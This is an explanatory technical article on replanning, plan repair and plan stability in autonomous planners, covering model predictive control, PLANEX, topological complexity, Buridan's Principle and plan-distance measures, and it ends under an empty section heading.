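# When Autonomous Planners Should Replan and When They Should Keep Their Plan

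## What a plan is and what it means to change it

An autonomous planner is a machine or program that works out its own future actions and then carries them out. Driverless cars, Mars rovers and software agents all use one. The world rarely behaves exactly as the planner predicted, so the planner must repeatedly decide whether to keep its plan or change it.

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a point ten metres straight ahead. A block two metres wide stands halfway there, with its centre two centimetres to the left of the robot's straight path, and the robot can pass it on either side. If we treat the robot as a point and ignore the block's depth, the route round the right-hand edge is 10.190 metres long and the route round the left-hand edge is 10.206, so the right is shorter by 1.6 centimetres. If the robot's camera then places the block four centimetres further to the right, the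 left-hand route becomes shorter by the same amount, and a planner that only minimises distance will send the robot that way instead. The route lengths have hardly changed, but the two paths are two metres apart at the block, and a path halfway between them runs into it.

A *plan* is a sequence of future actions the agent intends to take, such as turning 11 degrees right, driving to the edge of the block, turning 22 degrees left and driving to the target. Some plans leave the order of some actions undecided. The *horizon* is how far into the future the plan reaches. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state or observation, such as "steer for the edge that offers the shorter way round". This policy covers the whole room, including places that no plan passes through, so it doesn't need revising when the robot drifts. Its output can still change abruptly, because the same rule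 can give "right" for one camera reading and "left" for the next. The camera's four-centimetre shift is a *perturbation*, a small change in the state, the measurement, the model or the reward.

### The loop of sensing, planning, acting and monitoring

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The robot combines raw sensor data into an estimate of where it is and what surrounds it, then chooses and carries out a motion, which changes what the sensors pick up next. In practice, the parts of this cycle run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the camera software processes about 30 images a second, the map updates twice a second, the planner produces ten plans a second and the flight controller issues 200 commands a second. The controller therefore makes about twenty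 corrections for every new plan, which removes small deviations without any action by the planner. The planner may also be working from a map that is half a second old.

Monitoring means comparing sensor readings with what the plan predicted. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, places monitoring between sensing and planning. When the monitor detects a relevant change, the planner receives a new starting state, possibly new goals, and any constraints left over from the old plan. A planner that computes a new plan at every time step can do without a separate monitor.

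*Model predictive control* (MPC) works this way. One cycle has four steps:

1. Measure the current state $x_t$.
2. Use a model of the system to find the inputs $u_t, u_{t+1}, \ldots, u_{t+N-1}$ that give the lowest cost over the next $N$ steps.
3. Apply the first input, $u_t$, and nothing else.
4. Discard the other inputs, move the horizon forward by one step and start again.

For a linear system, the second step is the problem

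$$\min \; h(x_{t+N}) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_{t+k}, u_{t+k}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+k+1} = A x_{t+k} + B u_{t+k},$$

together with limits on the states and inputs. Here $g$ is the cost of each step and $h$ is a terminal cost, which stands in for everything beyond the horizon. Throwing away most of a freshly computed plan looks wasteful, but it is how new measurements get in. Chemical engineers took up the method in the 1970s, when computers were slow and so were the processes they controlled. Gammelli and colleagues report that robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

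A car that plans over a short horizon may brake too late for an obstacle and reach a state from which no input can prevent a crash. Designers guard against this with the terminal cost and a terminal set, a region where the plan must end and from which they know the system can continue safely.

The formula contains no term for the previous plan. A common variant adds a penalty for changing the input from one step to the next, which ties the first new input to the last one applied, but the formula still doesn't include the rest of the old plan.

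### Thrashing and outdated plans

Suppose that the two-route robot drives at one metre per second and computes ten plans a second, so it drives ten centimetres on each plan. Suppose also, as an artificial worst case, that the camera's error alternates, placing the block two centimetres left of centre, then two centimetres right, and so on. The first plan goes right because that route looks 1.6 centimetres shorter. After the robot has driven ten centimetres, the right would look 2.4 centimetres shorter if the reading had stayed the same, but the reading has changed, and the left now looks 0.8 centimetres shorter. The robot wobbles along the centre line for about two metres, until one step sideways outweighs the camera error and it settles on a side. The indecision adds only about 15 centimetres to its path. With errors of ten centimetres either way, no single step would outweigh the error,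 and the robot would keep moving from side to side in front of the block without getting round it.

This is *thrashing*, or switching repeatedly between plans without making progress. Each of those plans was the best available given the reading it was based on.

The opposite failure is to keep following a plan that no longer fits the world. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an example from the Stanford Research Institute, where the STRIPS program planned for a wheeled robot. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the rooms has three errors. The model misplaces the first box, which is already next to the second, omits another box that blocks the way, and shows a closed door as open. STRIPS produces a six-step plan that would work if the model were correct. A robot that followed it blindly would drive into the omitted box,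 push where there is no box, and then head for the closed door to fetch the third box.

Fikes wrote PLANEX, the program that supervised execution, to deal with such cases. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives a fuller account and lists what a supervisor must be able to establish at every step: whether the actions so far have had the expected results, which part of the plan still has to run, and whether that part can run in the current state of the world. To establish these, PLANEX uses a list of facts for each point in the plan, called a kernel. The kernel before step four, for instance, contains every fact that steps four, five and six require but do not produce themselves. PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal and carries out the step that belongs to the latest kernel that holds. If the final kernel holds, the task is done, and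 if none holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS.

In the box example, this simple search produces varied behaviour. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the model and tries the same step again. It finds no box where the first one should be, takes a picture and corrects the model. In the corrected model, the first two boxes are already together, so PLANEX skips the step that would have pushed them together. At the closed door, no kernel holds. STRIPS then finds a five-step detour through a third room that leads back to the last step of the original plan, which PLANEX executes. The backward search also removes some of STRIPS's mistakes, such as an action that the next action undoes.

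Fikes and colleagues considered computing a whole new plan after every step. They granted that this would remove many of their difficulties, but rejected it as obviously requiring too much computation. MPC now does much the same thing on ordinary hardware, so that objection no longer applies to many robots. Faster computation doesn't prevent thrashing, though, and if anything it gives the robot more chances to switch plans.

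### Five responses to a surprise

A planner that meets something unexpected can do one of five things. The table shows them for the robot when it has chosen the right-hand route.

| What the robot finds | Response | What becomes of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A bump has pushed it one centimetre off its path | Continue | It stands, and the steering corrects the error |
| The block reaches ten centimetres further right than expected | Edit locally | Same route, with the turning point moved |
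| A chair stands on the path beyond the block | Repair | The way round the block stays, and new steps lead round the chair |
| A second block closes the gap on the right | Replan | The planner starts afresh from the current position |
| Both gaps are closed | Abandon | The robot gives up the goal or takes another |

Writers on planning use these terms differently, and many call everything below the first row "replanning". In the narrow sense, *replanning* means computing a new plan from the current state without trying to preserve the old one, while *plan repair* changes the broken part of a plan and keeps the rest. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* defines repair more broadly, as any use of an existing plan to solve a similar problem. PLANEX's detour through the third room is repair by either definition. Talamadupula and colleagues illustrate replanning with a planetary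 rover that detects a rock ahead. The rock makes the current path useless, the rover has to react at once, and a new path works better than trying to salvage the old one. Giving up one goal for another is called "regoaling".

The labels describe how the planner treats the old plan, and the new plan can look quite different from what the label suggests. A paper in *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution* (Roberts, Vaquero and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheduler for NASA's Mars 2020 rover. Whenever an activity ends earlier or later than expected, the scheduler can build a new schedule by placing activities in order of priority. If an early finish has freed enough time and energy, the rover might take a large mosaic of images lasting 400 seconds instead of a small one lasting 100. This is replanning, even though the two schedules might appear to differ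 by only one substitution.

### When to compute, whether to adopt, how close to stay

The word "replanning" also covers three separate decisions: when to compute a new plan, whether to adopt it, and how close it should stay to the old one. Basic MPC computes a new plan at every time step and adopts it regardless of how close it is to the old one. PLANEX computes a new plan only when no kernel holds, adopts the plan STRIPS returns, and stays close to the old plan by aiming for a point on it.

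It helps to treat these decisions separately because each has its own remedies. The two-route robot can safely compute ten plans a second if it is slow to adopt them. For instance, it could use *hysteresis*, a rule that keeps the current choice until an alternative is better by a set margin. An *event trigger*, a condition that starts a new computation when it is met, controls only the timing, so even a well-timed plan can differ needlessly from the previous one.

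A new plan can be close to the old one in more than one sense. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) starts from a planning problem with initial state $I$ and goals $G$. When the world changes, the problem becomes $\langle I', G' \rangle$, and the planner must solve it subject to a set of constraints $\psi$ that come from the old plan. If $\psi$ is empty, the planner restarts. The set can instead require a plan with similar actions, or one that honours the commitments on which other agents rely. The paper expresses all three versions in a form that a single planner can solve and compares them in a simulated warehouse. The measures turned out to be poor substitutes for one another. If the rover Spirit relies on the rover Opportunity to relay its data to Earth, for instance, Opportunity can keep nine of its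 ten planned actions and still drop the one that Spirit needs.

### Two meanings of "stability"

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, introduced "stability" as the now usual term for how close a new plan is to the old one. They compared replanning from scratch with a program that adapts the existing plan, and found that adapting kept more of the old plan and could also be faster. Fox and colleagues borrowed the term by analogy from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which covers repair methods for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones.

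Plan stability is only loosely analogous to stability in control engineering. To a control engineer, a system is stable when it settles at its target and returns there after a disturbance. This is a property of the system's motion, and having a valid plan at every moment does not guarantee it. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an MPC controller can respect all its constraints indefinitely and still fail to bring the system to rest at its target. *Plan stability* is a property of revisions, and it is high when they change the plan little. Either kind of stability can occur without the other. The two-route robot with the two-centimetre camera error reverses its plan about twenty times and still reaches its target. A robot that keeps driving at a closed door has perfect plan stability because it never changes its plan, but it does not reach its target.

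## Why the best plan can change abruptly

A four-centimetre shift in a camera reading made the two-route robot switch to the other side of the block, although the length of its best route hardly changed. A better planner would also have switched, because the switch comes from choosing the best of several separate options.

### The cost varies smoothly while the plan jumps

In rounder numbers, the right route costs 10.0 and the left costs 10.1. If the right route's cost rises by $c$, perhaps because the floor on that side is getting slippery, the cost of the best plan is $V(c) = \min(10.0 + c,\; 10.1)$.

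| Rise $c$ | Right | Left | Cost of the best plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.10 | 10.00 | right |
| 0.09 | 10.09 | 10.10 | 10.09 | right |
| 0.10 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 10.10 | either |
| 0.11 | 10.11 | 10.10 | 10.10 | left |

The best cost climbs steadily and then levels off, without a gap anywhere. The best plan switches sides at $c = 0.10$.

The French mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result, now called the maximum theorem, in 1959. Under the theorem, the cost of the best plan varies continuously with the circumstances, such as the position of the block, if two conditions hold. First, the cost of a plan must vary continuously with the plan and the circumstances. Second, the set of permitted plans must never be empty, must be compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges), and must vary continuously with the circumstances.

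The best plans have a weaker property, *upper hemicontinuity*. If the circumstances approach a limit and the best plans along the way approach some plan, that plan is among the best at the limit. A plan that is clearly worse than the best therefore cannot become the best after an arbitrarily small change, but a plan that ties for best can stop being best after one, as the right-hand route does when $c$ passes 0.10. If there is only one best plan, and this remains true in all nearby circumstances, the plan varies continuously too, so the robot's turning point moves by only a centimetre when the edge of the block does.

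### What it costs to keep the old plan

Suppose that the world changes and the cost of every plan moves by at most $e$, up or down. Write $J(p)$ for the old cost of a plan $p$ and $J'(p)$ for its new cost. If $p$ was the best plan before the change and $q$ is the best plan after it, then

$$J'(p) \;\le\; J(p) + e \;\le\; J(q) + e \;\le\; J'(q) + 2e.$$

The middle step holds because $p$ was the best plan before the costs changed, and the other two hold because no cost changes by more than $e$. Keeping the old plan is therefore at most $2e$ worse than switching to the new best plan. The difference can reach $2e$. For example, if two routes both cost 10.0, and then one rises by 0.1 while the other falls by 0.1, a robot that stays on the first route does 0.2 worse than if it had switched.

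If the old plan $p$ was better than every other plan by at least $g$, the same steps show that keeping it loses at most $2e - g$. With costs of 10.0 and 10.1 and $e = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.1. With $e$ below 0.05, the right-hand route stays the best. In the camera example, a robot that ignored the new reading would have lost only 1.6 centimetres on a ten-metre drive.

The $e$ in this bound is the total change since the plan was last the best, so small changes can add up. If costs drift by up to 0.01 in each of fifty planning cycles, the loss from keeping the plan can reach 1.0.

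### When a small change breaks the old plan

The bound is useless if a small change in the world can make the old plan much worse. The two-route robot has this problem from the start, because its shortest route touches the corner of the block. If the block reaches one centimetre further right than expected, the best right-hand route grows by only about four millimetres, but a robot that follows the old one hits the corner. Model predictive control with no safety margin has the same weakness, since the optimal path often runs along the edge of what the constraints allow.

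Assigning a numerical penalty to collisions doesn't make the bound useful. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000, then $e$ is about 990, and the bound allows a loss of almost 2,000.

In other cases, the cost of the best plan jumps as well. Suppose the robot is 60 centimetres wide, the gap on the right measures 60.5 centimetres, the gap on the left is closed, and the only other way round has a cost of 16. If the right-hand gap narrows by one centimetre, the robot no longer fits and the best cost jumps from 10 to 16. The maximum theorem doesn't cover this case, because all the routes through that gap disappear from the permitted set at once.

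A planner must therefore check that the old plan still works before considering how little it would lose by keeping it. PLANEX used kernels to make this check for STRIPS plans.

### The action gap

For a policy, the lead of the best option becomes a quantity that varies from state to state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with higher values being better. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines the *action gap* as the difference between the best action $a^*(s)$ and its closest competitor:

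$$g(s) = Q^*(s, a^*(s)) - \max_{a \neq a^*(s)} Q^*(s,a).$$

Suppose a planner's values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Pokou proves that its policy can differ from the optimal one only in states where the best action's lead over the runner-up, $g(s)$, is at most $2\varepsilon$. The errors can lower the best action's value by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise a competitor's by at most $\varepsilon$, so an action that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ still ranks first. The same reasoning underlies the $2e$ bound, which shows where the decision is safe.

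If values vary continuously with the state, the gap between two actions' values is zero on the boundary between the regions where each is best. Close to the boundary the gap is small, so errors in the estimated values can flip the decision. For the two-route robot at its starting point, the gap between "right" and "left" grows by about 0.8 centimetres for every centimetre that the block's centre lies off the straight path. If the planner misjudges each route by up to one centimetre, it can choose the wrong route only when the block's centre is within about 2.5 centimetres of the path.

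This definition of the gap works only for a finite list of actions. If a robot can steer at any angle, another angle is always almost as good as the best one, so the gap would be zero everywhere. In that case, it is more useful to compare the best route on one side of an obstacle with the best route on the other.

### Why a tiny change in reward can overturn a policy

The reward, the score that defines what the agent is trying to achieve, can also be wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses reward errors in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action earns a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

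If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no optimal value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Combined with Pokou's result, this bound implies that the policy can change only in states where the action gap is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.001 could change the best action in any state with a gap of 0.2 or less. An agent that looks further ahead therefore needs a more accurate reward.

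In a state where two actions tie, no change is small enough to be safe. Xu proves this by constructing the change:

1. Take a reward $R_0$ with optimal values $Q_0$, and a state $s_0$ in which a finite number of actions, among them $a_1$ and $a_2$, tie for best. Suppose that the policy picks $a_1$.
2. Choose a continuous "bump" function $\varphi$ with values between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at $(s_0, a_2)$ and 0 at every other action that ties for best in $s_0$.
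3. Raise the values slightly, to $Q_\varepsilon = Q_0 + \varepsilon\varphi$.
4. Work backwards to the reward that has these optimal values:
$$R_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_\varepsilon(s',a')\big],$$
where $s'$ is the next state.

The last step rearranges the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The new reward differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. But for every positive $\varepsilon$, $a_2$ is the only best action in $s_0$, so the policy jumps from $a_1$ to $a_2$. The map from rewards to optimal policies is therefore discontinuous at $R_0$. If the policy had originally picked $a_2$, a bump at $a_1$ would force the opposite jump. Starting from the values keeps the proof short, because changing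 the reward directly would also alter the value of every state from which the agent can reach $s_0$.

How much this matters depends on how common ties are. In the room with the block, a tie occurs only if the block is exactly central. Xu argues that ties are common when developers train language models to reason, because a reward based only on the final answer is the same for every derivation that reaches it. A slight penalty for length then abruptly moves the optimum to short derivations, which may be what the developer wants. However, the proof applies to exactly optimal policies, which training only approximates, so only measurements can establish whether trained policies change this abruptly.

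### Farber's theorem on continuous motion planners

All of these jumps came from comparing costs or rewards, but ignoring cost does not generally prevent them. Farber (2001) proved in *Topological complexity of motion planning* that, in all but the simplest spaces, no planner can always give similar routes to similar problems, even if it accepts long routes.

Let $X$ be the robot's *configuration space*, the set of all positions it can take. A motion planner takes a start $A$ and a goal $B$ and returns a path from $A$ to $B$ within $X$. The planner is *continuous* if a small change in $A$ or $B$ changes the whole path only slightly. The space is *contractible* if it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. An empty rectangular room is contractible, but a room with a pillar is not, because a loop around the pillar cannot shrink to a point without crossing the pillar. Farber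 proved that a continuous motion planner exists if and only if $X$ is contractible.

A continuous planner exists exactly when the space can be contracted to a point. If there is such a planner, it supplies a path from a fixed start $A_0$ to every point $B$. If every point moves back along its path at the same time, the whole space slides to $A_0$. Neighbouring points have similar paths, so they stay together and the space contracts. Conversely, if the space contracts to $A_0$, the robot can get from $A$ to $B$ by following the track that $A$ takes to $A_0$ and then the track of $B$ in reverse. This path varies continuously with $A$ and $B$, but it can be much longer than necessary, since it passes through $A_0$ even when $A$ and $B$ are next to each other.

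The first half of the proof uses only one starting point, so a robot that always leaves from one charging station has the same problem.

If a robot on a circular track always follows the shorter arc to its goal, its path varies smoothly as the goal moves until the goal is directly opposite, where a tiny shift can reverse the robot's direction. A robot that always drives anticlockwise avoids this reversal. But if the goal starts at the robot's position and moves slightly clockwise, the path changes from no movement to almost a full lap.

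Each of these two rules is continuous wherever the other fails, so together they cover every case. The *topological complexity* of a space $X$, written $\mathbf{TC}(X)$, is the smallest number of rules needed to cover all pairs of start and goal, where each rule is continuous on its own open region of pairs. It is 1 for contractible spaces and 2 for the circle.

Farber's *Instabilities of Robot Motion* gives the example of a robot on an island with a lake in the middle. Suppose the start stays fixed while the goal moves once around the lake and back to its original position. A path that changed continuously would end up with an extra turn around the lake. But the start and goal are the same as before, so the planner must return the original path, which means the path can't have changed continuously. The room with the block has the same topology as this island, and its topological complexity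 is also 2.

The same paper introduces the *order of instability* of a planner. This is the largest number $r$ for which some start-goal pair has pairs governed by $r$ different rules arbitrarily close to it. Roughly, it counts the essentially different motions that a tiny input error can produce. Farber proved that when the configuration space $X$ is smooth, the lowest order of instability a planner can achieve is $\mathbf{TC}(X)$.

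The minimum grows with the number of moving parts. For an unobstructed arm made of $n$ bars, Farber calculated a topological complexity of $n+1$ if the arm moves in a plane and $2n+1$ if it moves in space. For $n$ points that must not collide, Farber and Yuzvinsky (2002), in *Topological Robotics*, found a minimum order of instability of $2n-2$ in the plane and $2n-1$ in space. Any central planner for ten point-sized robots on a warehouse floor therefore has at least one situation in which a tiny error can lead to any of 18 different joint motions. Błaszczyk (2016), in *Topological complexity and efficiency of motion planning algorithms*, found that requiring efficient paths changes the topological complexity by at most 1.

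The theorem applies to planners that must handle every goal in the space. If the two-route robot always starts south of the block and its goal is always north of the block, "pass on the right" is a continuous rule, but the robot drives farther than necessary whenever the left route is shorter.

### Buridan's Principle

Farber's theorem puts no limit on how long the planner may think. A deadline adds a further difficulty, which Lamport (2012), in *Buridan’s Principle*, explains with the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote the paper in 1984. His argument has four premises:

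1. The input varies continuously. The ass can start at any position $x$ between one bale at 0 and the other at 1.
2. The mechanism is continuous. The position $A_t(x)$ of the ass at time $t$ is a continuous function of its starting position. Lamport takes this from physics, where small differences at the start make small differences at any given later time.
3. The decision is discrete, and different inputs lead to different outcomes. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$, and no position in between counts as a choice.
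4. There is a deadline $t$, by which the ass must have reached a bale or starve.

A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. So however late the deadline $t$ is, there is a range of starting positions, of nonzero width, that leave the ass between the bales at time $t$. No continuous mechanism can therefore guarantee a discrete decision based on a continuous input within a fixed time.

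Lamport argues that a default such as "if you can't decide, stop" would not remove the borderline for the ass or for a driver at a railway crossing, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. That is another discrete decision based on a continuous input, so it has its own borderline. Further defaults only move the borderline again. The argument does not depend on how the decision is made, so a cleverer mechanism cannot avoid the problem.

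Giving up one of the premises helps. Lamport's example is a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If he keeps his speed, he hits the tree on some approaches. If he gives up the deadline and brakes harder the more directly he is heading for the tree, he never hits it. He may sit in front of it for a long time, but this is unlikely. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can give up discreteness and take half of each, but a robot that steers halfway between left and right drives into the block.

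Always going right would also remove the decision. Lamport considers this unworkable as a general policy because no driver will pass to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. A rule with an exception for such trees would again have borderline cases.

Computer engineers have encountered this problem in circuits that must decide whether a signal arrived before or after a clock tick. Lamport reports that the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes failure negligible. He acknowledges that no experiment can demonstrate continuity or an unlimited delay. He draws the practical lesson that a decision may, in rare cases, take far longer than usual.

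A planner that runs on a computer risks freezing mainly while it converts the sensor's signal into a number. After that, comparing two route costs takes a fixed time and always yields an answer, so the robot is unlikely to freeze. It is more likely to reach a clear decision on each reading but change it on the next, much like Lamport's driver at the crossing, who hesitates and switches between brake and accelerator.

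### What randomness and memory can change

Choosing randomly among tied plans doesn't make the policy continuous. Xu shows that if the agent chooses among $m$ tied actions with equal probability, the same bump moves all the probability to one of them. With two tied routes, the probability of taking one of them jumps from 1/2 to 1.

A robot can avoid the jump by choosing its direction at random, with odds that shift gradually as the goal moves. Suppose the goal on the circular track lies a fraction $f$ of a lap away in the anticlockwise direction. The robot goes anticlockwise with probability $1-f$ and clockwise with probability $f$. A goal directly opposite gives even odds, and as the goal approaches the robot from either side, the chance of a near-complete lap falls to zero. The odds are continuous everywhere, but the robot drives farther than it needs to. For a goal a quarter of a lap away,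 it drives three-eighths of a lap on average. Farber (2004), in *Collision Free Motion Planning on Graphs*, proved that such randomised planners exist whenever $\mathbf{TC}(X)$ is finite, and that they need at least $\mathbf{TC}(X)$ candidate paths. Entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, has a similar effect. Xu proves that it makes the policy vary continuously with the reward, with some loss of performance.

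In both cases, only the probabilities vary smoothly. The robot still drives one way or the other, and if it makes a new random choice ten times a second near the borderline, it will switch back and forth more than a planner without randomness. To benefit from the random choice, it has to remember the result and stick to it.

Buridan's Principle also holds for systems with randomness. Vibration prevents anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but Lamport points out that if the ball lands near the edge by accident, vibration is as likely to hold it there as to knock it off.

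A planner that remembers its current plan is less likely to switch back after an abrupt change. Suppose the robot uses hysteresis with a margin of 0.2, so it changes routes only when the cost of its own route exceeds the other's by at least 0.2. At costs of 10.1 for its own route and 10.0 for the other, it stays on its route. The plan still changes abruptly when the difference reaches 0.2, and the planner must still judge borderline cases there. But once the robot has switched, the difference must swing by 0.4 in the other direction to send it back, and small sensor errors cannot cause a swing that large.

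This does not help with the robot's first choice, because the robot has no current plan to prefer. Remembering the current plan also does not make it safe to continue when the gap ahead has closed, so any rule for keeping a plan needs an exception for plans that no longer work.

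## How to measure how much a plan has changed

When the old plan no longer works, a planner can look for a new one that resembles it. People may have checked the old plan by hand, operators may have learned what to expect from it, and other robots may have based their own plans on it. To choose the closer of two new plans, the planner must measure how much each differs from the old one.

### Counting the actions that differ

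The standard number, from Fox and colleagues, is the *plan distance*. It is the number of actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one, plus the number in the new plan that are missing from the old one:

$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|.$$

The formula treats each plan as a multiset, so it counts how many times each action appears and ignores the order. If the old plan $\pi$ contains "recharge" three times and the new plan $\pi'$ contains it once, that adds two to the distance.

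Suppose an agent stands at (4,0) on a grid, four squares to the right of the bottom left corner, and has to reach a key at (0,3). Its plan has seven moves: left to (3,0), up two squares, left three squares and up one to the key. After the first move, it finds a wall blocking the way up. It could go left along the bottom row and then up to the key. It could also step back to (4,0), go up two squares and left one, and rejoin the old plan at (3,2).

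| New plan | Moves | Old moves dropped | New moves added | Plan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the bottom row | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Back and round the wall | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The second plan is closer to the original because it keeps four of the old moves, while the first plan keeps only the final move. But the second plan is two moves longer, and it begins by undoing the step the agent has just taken. Plan distance doesn't measure the time or other resources a plan uses, so a designer who cares about both has to weigh them against each other, for instance by adding a penalty, the *stability price*, for each unit of distance.

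Both distances include the move the agent has already made, which neither new plan repeats. Measured against only the six remaining moves, they would be 10 and 6.

Counting both removed and added actions isn't always appropriate either. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that other agents that rely on the old plan only need to hear about the removed actions, which number six and three in the example. A human supervisor who wants an explanation of the new plan will also ask about the added ones.

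### Finding the closest plan

Earlier repair programs tried to keep much of the old plan but could not guarantee that no closer plan existed. A method called Resa, short for "repair for stability", provides that guarantee. It rewrites the planning problem so that the cost of a plan equals its distance from the old plan, and then hands the problem to an ordinary planner that looks for the cheapest solution. The rewritten problem has four rules:

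1. Each action from the old plan is free, up to the number of times the old plan used it.
2. Any other action costs 1, and so does any extra repeat of an old one.
3. A special "switch" action ends the plan proper. After it, the planner can only settle accounts.
4. The planner must write off every old action it has not used, at a cost of 1 each, before the problem counts as solved.

On the grid, the route along the bottom row has a total cost of 11 (5 for new moves and 6 for write-offs), while the route round the wall has a total cost of 7 (4 and 3). The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one closest to the old plan. The rewriting adds only a few facts and actions for each step of the old plan, so the problem description stays manageable. It also discards the original action costs, so Resa chooses eight moves over six.

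Resa's developers tested it on seven families of problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition. They took a short plan from the competition, changed the starting state by executing one, two or five random actions, and asked for a plan from there. Delfi1, which won the competition's contest for optimal planners, had 30 minutes for each of 318 problems. It solved 243 from scratch and 222 through Resa. After one random action, the two approaches solved almost the same number of problems, 82 and 83 out of 106. After five, planning from scratch solved 79 and Resa solved 71, perhaps because less of the old plan was still useful.

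The plans from Resa were much closer to the originals. These are the average distances over the problems that Delfi1 solved both ways:

| Problem family | Replanning from scratch | Resa |
|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| Caldera | 4.0 | 0 |
| Data-Net | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Nurikabe | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Settlers | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Spider | 37.5 | 10.4 |
| Termes | 28.9 | 0.7 |

In Caldera, the old plan's actions still solved every one of these problems, perhaps in a different order. Replanning changed about four actions on average, though none had to change. An optimal planner that starts from scratch does not favor the old plan over another of equal cost.

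The guarantee holds only if the planner finds an optimal solution. Lama, a faster planner that finds good but not necessarily optimal solutions, did badly with Resa in Termes, where plans are very long. Its repaired plans had an average distance of 1,028, compared with 683 for its plans from scratch. LPG-adapt, a repair program that offers no guarantee, could handle three of the seven families. In two of them it came close to the minimum, with average distances of 4.9 (minimum 1.9) and 0.8 (minimum 0.7). In Agricola, its average distance was 110, compared with 18 for Resa.

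### Whether repair saves time

Fox and colleagues found that their repair program could be faster than replanning. It builds on LPG, a planner that starts with a flawed plan and improves it by local search, and it uses the old plan as the flawed starting plan. The program handled changes that come between planning and execution, so it could not repair a plan that had failed halfway through. Gerevini and Serina also found that adapting a plan can be much faster in practice than replanning. Their method replans only within limited stretches of time around the broken parts.

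These findings seem to conflict with Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler's 1995 proof that, in the worst case, changing an old plan is no more efficient than making a new one (summarised in *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023).

Repairing a plan can be as hard as planning from scratch, even after a small change. Suppose a warehouse has a hundred parcels to deliver and a button that delivers them all at once, so the plan is to press the button. If the button breaks, only one fact has changed, but nothing in the old plan is worth keeping, and the repair program must solve the entire delivery problem. Since anyone could add such a button to any planning problem, a repair program that was always fast would also be a fast planner for every problem. Requiring the program to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make repair even harder.

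The proof and the experiments are compatible because the proof is about the worst case, while the experiments mostly used disturbances that left much of the old plan usable. A designer can expect repair to save time when failures are local, but can't rely on it to meet a deadline.

Talamadupula and colleagues found in a warehouse experiment that planning from scratch was orders of magnitude faster than planning for similarity to the old plan, even on small problems. They had turned each old action into an extra goal, with a penalty for leaving it out. This gave the planner more to optimise, and it reused none of its earlier search. LPG-based repair, by contrast, saves time by starting its search from the old plan, which is also part of the reason its new plans stay close to the old one.

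### What counts as a repair

Hierarchical planners use a library of methods to break a large task, such as photographing a crater, into smaller ones. If a method fails halfway, it is not obvious which new plans should count as repairs of the old one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* examines three programs based on different definitions of a repair.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER first try another way to carry out the failed task, and move up to larger tasks only if that doesn't work. Rewrite searches for a complete plan that the library could have produced from the beginning and that starts with exactly the actions already carried out. It does not try to preserve the remaining steps, so it replans in the narrow sense.

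For example, a satellite calibrates its camera and turns towards its target, but then the camera loses its calibration. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER calibrate it again. Rewrite finds no repair, because the library always puts an observation between two calibrations, and the first calibration is already part of the plan's history. However, Rewrite can reinterpret the actions already carried out as the start of a different method, which allows some repairs that SHOPFixer cannot make. The paper proves that Rewrite and SHOPFixer can each make repairs that the other cannot, whereas IPyHOPPER can make every repair that SHOPFixer can.

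The experiments covered 70 problems about satellites, planetary rovers and factory orders. They ran each problem 50 times, with one random disturbance and a five-minute limit. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every satellite plan, and Rewrite repaired 60% to 85%. On the factory order problems, SHOPFixer and Rewrite always succeeded, while IPyHOPPER's success rate fell to 72% to 78% on the three largest.

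IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on small problems because it does little bookkeeping. SHOPFixer records which steps depend on each other, and on larger problems this saved more time than it took. Rewrite was often the slowest, although it had not yet been optimized for speed.

A success rate depends partly on what the program accepts as a repair. The paper reports success and run time but not plan distance, so it doesn't show which of the three stays closest to the old plan.

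### Where counting actions goes wrong

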